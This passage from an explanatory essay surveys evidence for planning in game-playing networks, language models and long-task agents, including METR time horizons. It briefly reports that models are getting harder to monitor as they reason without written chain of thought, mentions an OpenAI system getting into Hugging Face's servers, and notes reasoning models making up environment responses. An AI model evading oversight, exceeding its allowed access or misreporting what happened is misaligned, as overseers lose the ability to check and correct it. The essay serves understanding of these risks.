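Giving the agent a grid-shaped memory and several ticks per move did help, and a version with an ordinary memory solved only 74 per cent of levels. But these features do not seem to amount to a built-in planner. This kind of memory layer was invented to forecast rain, and nothing in it compares routes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in agents with only one tick per move, and in a network with no memory between moves.

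### Turning search into a policy

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which learned from reward alone, the strongest chess networks learn from the results of a search algorithm that engineers wrote. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaZero, which started from random play and was given only the rules.

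AlphaZero's network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. These guide a tree search like MuZero's. Let *p* be the network's probability for a move, π the share of the search's visits that the move received, *v* the predicted result, and *z* the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

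(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves and the last term keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 20 per cent, but the search spends 70 per cent of its visits there. Training pushes the 20 towards 70. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds still better moves, which become the next targets. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in this way shortly before AlphaZero, as "its own teacher".

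How much of the search ends up in the network? Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor, with and without their search. These are the Elo ratings:

| Network | Most probable move, no search | Move with the best predicted result, no tree search | 400 search simulations per move |
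| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search still matters a great deal. Leela with search is rated 566 Elo points above its policy alone, enough to score about 96 per cent in a match between them. But Leela's policy alone is only 178 points below AlphaZero with search. A better policy can make up for much of the missing search, at least in a game that the network has played millions of times. The policy does not transfer to other games, though. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on these methods, notes that AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go well, whereas the same search procedure works for both games.

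### Strong chess without tree search

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, without self-play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one processor more than 24 years. The network learned to predict these estimates. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorised the answers, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

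This network scores each of the 30 or so legal moves, and a program picks the highest. That is a search one move deep, although people often call the network "searchless". *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network that names a move in a single forward pass, without even this search. It slightly outplayed the network of Ruoss and colleagues with a thirtieth of the computation. It also found each of White's moves in a famous game in which Nigel Short walked his king up the board over four turns. The network processed each position separately, so its moves formed a plan although it had no memory of one. It had learned from self-play games in which search chose the moves, so much of its skill came from search done in advance.

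The Ruoss network's rating against other programs was only 2299, lower than its rating against people. Part of the gap may come from comparing different groups of players, but the network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do. Its input leaves out earlier moves, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

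The chess network's oddest failure occurs when it is winning easily. It then gives several moves a predicted chance of winning near 100 per cent, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another, and end up with a draw. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

This failure is partly due to the labels, so it is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it seems, even though the network does play aimlessly when nothing keeps it to a plan. Whenever Stockfish saw a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether mate was two moves away or ten. A network that had learned to prefer quicker mates might finish its games without any search.

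### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that plays without an external search might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate.

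A player who finds the knight move by looking ahead must have thought about h4, the square of the third move. The researchers therefore made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original. Copying the third-move square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50 to 13 per cent. Copying other squares had much less effect, except for the changed square and the destination of the first move.

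They also found that one part of the twelfth layer often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that part to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

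So Leela's choice of move depends on a move it has not yet made. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, and they chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed this up and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, which get weaker with distance. (The count includes the opponent's moves, so the seventh is Leela's fourth.) When two lines were about equally good, interfering with the third move of one often made the network favour the other. This suggests that it weighs alternatives, although Cruz accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results.

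Nobody has found a planning module in Leela. Different parts of the network matter in different kinds of puzzle, and one part matters more when the line ends in checkmate. The parts that trace where a knight or rook could go next probably have many uses besides looking ahead. Leela therefore seems to fit the description in *Clarifying mesa optimization* of heuristics with pieces of search mixed in.

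### When heuristics win

The heuristics can also override the look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet, safe move.

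The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The third move was present in the activations, and blocking it made the correct first move even less likely. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. When they ran the search used during training on the same positions, it put 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move, so the fault was in the network and not in its training targets. Safe moves are usually good, and the network had learned to favour them too broadly.

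A network can form and evaluate a good plan that has too little influence on what the network does. A test that finds a planner inside a system is therefore not enough to predict the system's behaviour.

A maze-solving network that Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied in 2023 looks even less like a tidy planner. It came from the same experiments as the CoinRun agent. In training, it had to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese and could partly redirect the agent by editing them. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a messy system with several competing goals and a leaky goal slot. The researchers studied the network's goals rather than how it finds its way between the walls, so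 it may still contain some kind of hidden route-finding.

### Beyond small, visible worlds

These games are unusually well suited to planning because nothing is hidden, the rules never change, and every action in Sokoban has a certain result. The board also matches the layout of the network's memory, which made the plans easier to learn and much easier for researchers to find. Winning a contract or breaking into a server involves no comparable grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

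Some signs suggest that the ability is not tied to the exact training conditions. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the Sokoban agent changes its plan when walls appear or disappear partway through a level, which never happened in training. They also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man. These results are modest, since both worlds are small grids.

One counterexample is enough to refute premises 3 and 4, so the limits matter less for them than for predictions about other systems. The Sokoban agent is the best counterexample because its training involved no search. But it doesn't show that any particular larger network plans. Planning alone also doesn't make a system dangerous, since this agent can only push boxes around a board.

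## Planning inside language models

Text has no grid like Sokoban's board, so researchers studying language models have started with the simplest plan a model could make, which is to choose a word in advance and write towards it. They call this latent planning when it happens in the network's activations and is not written out in the text.

A system that chose each word without considering later ones could still write a lot of passable English. Rhyming verse would be harder, because when the system reached the end of the second line, there might be no rhyming word that made sense there.

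### Why reading a future word is not enough

A probe can sometimes predict from a model's activations what the model will write several words later. As with the delivery robot's route, successful prediction does not show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

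*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict later tokens from models' activations while the models wrote out their reasoning. For the next two tokens, the right token was among a probe's five guesses more than half the time. The probes could predict much further ahead only in tasks whose written reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as working out whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. Later tokens in those tasks are easier to predict whether or not the model plans, so the longer range may not be evidence of planning.

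Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for latent planning, both of which require experiments that change the activations:

1. Forward planning: the model has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word or concept later than the very next token.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to the planned one and make it fit.

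The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition matters. A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. But the only word in between is "is", which the model would probably write whatever the capital was, so there is no sign that it was preparing for "Austin".

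These two conditions are weaker than the three tests for planning used earlier for the delivery robot and the Sokoban agent. They require a model to form a plan and act on it, but not to evaluate it. A model that chose the first rhyme it found, without checking where that rhyme would lead, could meet both.

### A carrot and a rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

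To find out how it did this, they trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computation using features. A feature is a unit that is active only when a particular concept is present, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the end of the line and then find a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

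When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the last word, since "like a" fits a line ending in "rabbit" better than one ending in "habit". The researchers also traced this link and found that the "rabbit" feature activates features for making comparisons, which make "like" more probable. The model therefore meets both conditions, at least in this couplet.

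The researchers also inserted plans of their own. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they inserted a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the couplet about the carrot, inserting "green" had an effect only at the line break.

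The experiments show that the two candidates influence the line, but not how the model chose one, so they don't establish that it searched. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise the rest, or the researchers' features may have missed some plans.

### The accountant test

Hanna and Ameisen used similar methods on five publicly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant", but "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". To choose correctly, the model has to select the noun before it writes the article.

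All five models usually wrote "a" when "a" was correct, which is easy because "a" is much more common in English. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models wrote "an" in some of them, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

The smaller models made mistakes even when they could find the answer. In a similar task, models had to continue the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they did not use this to choose the verb and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

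In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and these activated other features for writing "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this link in two ways:

- In sentences that a model had completed correctly, they set the planning features to zero. This made the model less likely to write "an" where it was needed.
- In sentences that a model had got wrong, they made the same kind of feature five times stronger. This made the correct "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

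Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

This result has two possible explanations that don't involve planning. First, the "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, rather than through intermediate features. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, and did harm as often as good, so the intermediate features matter. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is hard to rule out for that phrase, but much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they also found planning.

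The model plans only one word beyond the one it is about to write, but this is still useful evidence about premise 3. The planning features seem to represent the planned word wherever it matters, not only during planning. The mid-sized models had the same kinds of feature, but far fewer of them were active when the models made mistakes. So the ability seems to grow gradually out of parts that the network also uses for other things.

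### Looking for the rabbit in other models

Rhyming couplets showed less evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen models complete them. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but it seemed to begin most second lines with little planning. Towards the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound to rhyme with.

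Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, so these models meet the first condition. To test the second, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each new line and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach. The remaining words did not help, since with the new rhyme features still in place, the models were about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the altered line as after the original one.

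The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that became active just before a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while models were continuing children's stories, the models often wrote the chosen word, and sometimes also a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream".

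Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and found evidence of planning in all of them. Instead of looking for individual features, they used a simpler method called steering. To steer a model from rhymes with "pain" to rhymes with "sick", for example, they calculated

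*s* = 1.5 × (average activation for lines ending in "-ick" − average activation for lines ending in "-ain")

and added *s* to the activations at one token near the end of the first line. The rest of the computation ran as usual. In one couplet, a bird's song ended "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered the model towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

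The researchers tested backward planning by hiding the first line. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If a model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", nothing in the prompt shows that the line should rhyme. If the model still tends to end the line with "-ick", the earlier words must have been leading towards that ending. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered a line towards a new rhyme, the models produced that new rhyme again at a similar rate.

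Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers need "a" or "an", such as "a heart" or "an eye". When they steered a model from one answer to the other, it used the article that fits the new answer more often. This happened in all 23 models.

### Why the results disagree

The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a model reliably writes "an" where it should, while Maar and colleagues asked whether steering changes how often it does. A small model that writes "an" in 10 per cent of the cases that need it, and in 20 per cent after steering, would fail the first test but pass the second. The results are also compatible because Hanna and Ameisen found that planning features affect the article in mid-sized models that often get it wrong.

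The disagreement about couplets is harder to settle. When Hanna and Ameisen compared the altered lines with the original ones, they kept the new rhyme features in place, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in the line. Their automatic method for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so part of the old plan may have survived. Maar and colleagues averaged over dozens of lines, which captures more of the difference between two rhymes. But their test is easier to pass, since beating chance shows only that some lines lead towards the rhyme, and much of that effect may come from the last few words.

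Another problem is that steering worked reliably in every model only at the last word of the first line, where it comes close to changing the line itself. If the activations for "brick" start to resemble those for "pain", the model will later attend to that word and rhyme with "-ain", even if it has planned nothing in the meantime. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because a line break doesn't itself suggest a particular rhyme. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

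In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, the probes did far better, especially in large models. That evidence alone would suggest that many models have a plan at the line break.

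Ma and Rui then copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to it. These are the results for some of the larger models when they replaced the activations in all layers at one token:

| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word of the first line | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
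| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information that the probes had found at the line break. In that model, five attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another, are mainly responsible for moving the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Together they reproduced about 90 per cent of the effect of changing the line break at its most sensitive layer. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. It is not clear why this model differs from the others, but size alone cannot be the reason, since the largest Llama model is more than twice as big.

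A model without a plan at the line break could still form one halfway through the line, by looking back at the rhyme word, choosing an ending and preparing for it. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results do not exclude this. The closer studies of individual models suggest that something like this late planning is common. In the Qwen models, the rhyming mechanism starts working near the end of the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that pass on the planned rhyme, and these usually affect word choice only towards the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had planned "rabbit" before the line began, may be unusual.

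The evidence is more consistent in suggesting that these models lack a general planner. The two heads that pass on rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions, where other parts matter more. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found one mechanism for articles and another for couplets. They suggest that planning is hard for a network to learn, so training adds it one task at a time, starting where it most improves text prediction. This fits the description in *Clarifying mesa optimization* of separate circuits with some search mixed in, although none of these studies shows that the models search.

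### How many steps fit in one pass

All these plans cover a word, a phrase or at most a line of verse. A plan for a project would need to connect actions hours or days apart, and nobody has found anything like that in these models' activations. Hanna and Ameisen report little complex planning in Qwen-3, and say that even planning several tokens ahead was rare. Their results don't support the idea that a language model secretly works out a long scheme before it begins to write.

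Rhymes are a poor way to find the limit of latent planning, though, because a model can often produce one without looking far ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle that requires looking ahead. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections and identifies the target endpoint. The model must immediately name the first stop on the path to the target, without writing out any intermediate steps. All the paths look the same from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections between the centre and the target, much as the delivery robot works backwards from the desk.

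A tiny network trained only on this puzzle learned to handle paths of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after extra training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with some examples in its prompt. Reaching a given length means only doing detectably better than guessing. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path as they traced it, the models solved puzzles of twenty steps, the longest in the study, after very little training.

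The limit seems to come mainly from how the models learned. Language models trained directly on six-step puzzles never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could then solve some with up to eight steps. The networks could therefore carry out longer path searches than they could learn from scratch. Xu and colleagues explain that a model trained on long puzzles gets useful feedback only if it carries out every step correctly. In other, earlier work, small networks trained on both short and long puzzles managed at least 15 steps in one pass. Ordinary training data also mixes easy and hard problems, so models may learn deeper latent planning from it than these experiments suggest.

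### Unwritten reasoning in the newest models

The largest open models in these studies are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests such models before their release. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The models tested before it could do this only for problems that would take a strong student about six minutes at most.

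This takes far more unwritten work than choosing a rhyme, but it is not direct evidence of planning. The student's 40 minutes measure how hard the problem is, not how far ahead the model looks. A model might solve it through a long calculation or by recognising a shortcut, without comparing possible courses of action. The result does undermine the assumption that a model can do only simple things unless it writes out its reasoning. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics in its activations, the short plans found in Qwen and Gemma are weak evidence of how much planning its activations could support.

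The ability to reason without a written chain of thought seems to come largely from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links improvements in this ability to lower perplexity, which means more accurate text prediction. Developers work to lower perplexity because doing so tends to make models more capable overall, so unwritten reasoning is likely to keep improving even if nobody trains for it.

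OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends information through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the press report is right, Newport's claim that language models have no way to iterate no longer holds even for a single forward pass of one of the leading models.

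## Long tasks carried out by language-model agents

The plans researchers have found in language models' activations extend only a phrase or a line of verse ahead, but agents built on the same kind of model can work for hours towards one outcome. These agents connect their early steps to later ones mostly through ordinary text, which anyone can read.

### How an agent works through a long task

An agent consists of a language model, some tools and an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, that connects them. The tools might include a web browser, a file editor and a command line for running code. The agent works in the loop that Newport described. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

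A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task soon produces more than that. Many agents therefore keep notes in a file, and when the text gets too long, the program running the agent replaces the older part with a summary.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The owner asks an agent to find the cause and fix it without breaking any of the shop's tests, which are short programs that check whether each part works.

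| What happens | Where the goal is | Where the plan is | What evaluates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reads the payment code and writes a plan: reproduce the fault, find the cause, fix it, run the tests | The owner's request | Notes file | Nothing yet |
| It writes a new test that imitates a customer clicking "Pay" twice, and gets two charges | The owner's request | Notes file | The new test |
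| It considers disabling the button after one click, but predicts that a customer who reloads the page would still pay twice. It decides to number each order so that the payment server can reject repeats | The owner's request | Chain of thought | The model's own prediction |
| It makes the change. Two refund tests fail, because a refund carries the same number as the payment | The owner's request | Notes file, with a new line about refunds | The shop's tests |
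| The program replaces the older text with a summary. The model rereads its notes and fixes the refunds, and every test passes | Summary and notes | Notes file | The shop's tests |

In the third row, the model considers two courses of action and rejects one because of what it predicts would happen. An experimenter could test whether that prediction affects the choice by deleting the sentence about reloading the page and letting the model continue from there. The model might still number the orders if it had chosen to do so for reasons it didn't write down.

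The notes are harder to dismiss. The model's weights don't change during the task, so once the program has cut the older text, the model can use what it learned about refunds in later steps only through the summary, the notes or the files it has changed. If someone alters all of these, the agent has no other record.

The notes file stores the written plan but isn't a planning module, because it does no planning. If the owner deletes it, the model can write another. The program that runs the loop doesn't compare options either. The same model that forms and evaluates the options also writes the code and reads the error messages. Some developers use one call to the model to make the plan and others to carry it out, but often all the calls go to the same network and the "planner" is just a paragraph of instructions, much like Soar's file of comparison rules.

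If a defender of premise 3 counts the notes, the instructions and the loop together as a planning component, then premise 4 is false of most agents in use, and a short program can make it false of any capable model.

### Herd's view of the loop

Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who had studied executive function in the brain for about 20 years, argued in 2023 that such loops give a language model the executive function and memory of past events that it lacks on its own. Executive function is the brain's ability to direct its own processing, for instance by noticing that an approach isn't working and switching to another. Herd compared a language model on its own to a person who has excellent automatic language but neither of these abilities. Early agents such as AutoGPT added rough versions of both. He also compared these agents to the cognitive architecture ACT-R, with the language model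 choosing the next mental step and the surrounding program providing memory and links to the world.

AutoGPT got its main goal from the user but set its own subgoals, and Herd noticed that it could get stuck on one of them. Shallice and Burgess's patients with frontal injuries similarly spent too long on one errand and neglected the others.

Herd's description probably fits the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. AutoGPT's program had to prompt the model to list its plans and criticise its own work. Later models do much of this in their reasoning without being told, and the program that Newport described in 2026 does little beyond running the loop. Some of the executive function seems to have moved from the program into the model. If so, people who look for a planner in the program's code will find less and less of one, even as the agents get better at long tasks.

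### The case that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University made the most careful case that language models cannot plan. In their benchmark, PlanBench, a model reads a description of a problem, such as rearranging blocks, and must write a complete list of moves, which a program checks. Newport's figure of 12 per cent for GPT-4 came from this group's work.

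Kambhampati's group also disguised the blocks problems by replacing the names of the moves with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". This makes no difference to a program that searches, because the rules are the same. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary blocks problems but hardly any of the disguised ones. The group concluded that language models mostly recall plans that look right, and proposed pairing the models with programs that check each plan.

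The same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, but about 24 per cent of problems that needed at least 20 moves. The next year, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a well-known planning program, on standard problems. Disguising the names lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had for earlier models.

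So Kambhampati's group was right about the models it first tested, which had to produce a plan with little or no written reasoning. Its results did not show that a language model would need a separate search program. OpenAI did not publish how o1 worked, so o1 might have used something like a search. But DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and that model reasons at length with no search program attached. The effect of disguised names suggests that these models still rely partly on familiar patterns, as human chess players do.

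### How long the tasks have become

The best-known measure of agents' ability to complete long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

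METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve. In simplified form, if *t* is the human time, *h* the agent's horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, an agent's chance of success is one half. With *k* at 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to two hours. Success rates also vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

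METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them separately. This sense of "long" is close to what "long-horizon" means in the four-premise argument.

Horizons have grown quickly. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the tests contained few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

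Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, about six and a half months. METR (2026) judged a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

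Most of this ability depends on writing and acting. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, the model's 50 per cent horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A 40-hour week is 60 to 160 times as long as that probable range. The two studies used different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it supports Herd's idea that a model needs somewhere to work things out. Horizons without written reasoning are growing too. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that these horizons would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

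### How far to trust the time horizons

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimated rather than measured.

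Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks which take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as those which take half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

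A more serious objection is that real work is messier than these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on work inside two AI companies. According to Faisal, Naam put the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The forecasts were 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly six and nine hours. Critics have replied that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be well ahead. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also supports the objection. It reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

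The weakness seems to lie mainly in evaluation. In the online shop example, the tests showed the agent that its first fix was wrong. No test shows whether a research idea is good, so the agent has to judge for itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", though, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

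Evaluating options is part of planning, but doing it poorly is a different fault from lacking a planner, so this doesn't support premise 2. Poor judgement also affects some goals more than others. Breaking into a server, for example, gives clear feedback at nearly every step, because a password either works or it doesn't. OpenAI's system did this kind of task when it got into Hugging Face's servers.

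Freelance work falls between the tests and ordinary employment. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The score is the percentage of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This score shows that the agent can reach a distant outcome, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would respond to opposition, because nobody on these projects tries to stop it.

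### Do agents use what they can do?

An agent that can finish a week's work may still pursue its goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal they have been given. If *R* is the agent's average score, *R*₀ the score from acting at random, and *R*\* the score it would get by using its abilities fully, then

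goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, which showed how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the tower task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 18 cm, and the agent's towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its simulated ones.

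Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks involving blocks, and most fell short of full goal-directedness even with no more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Reasoning models couldn't be tested properly because they often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

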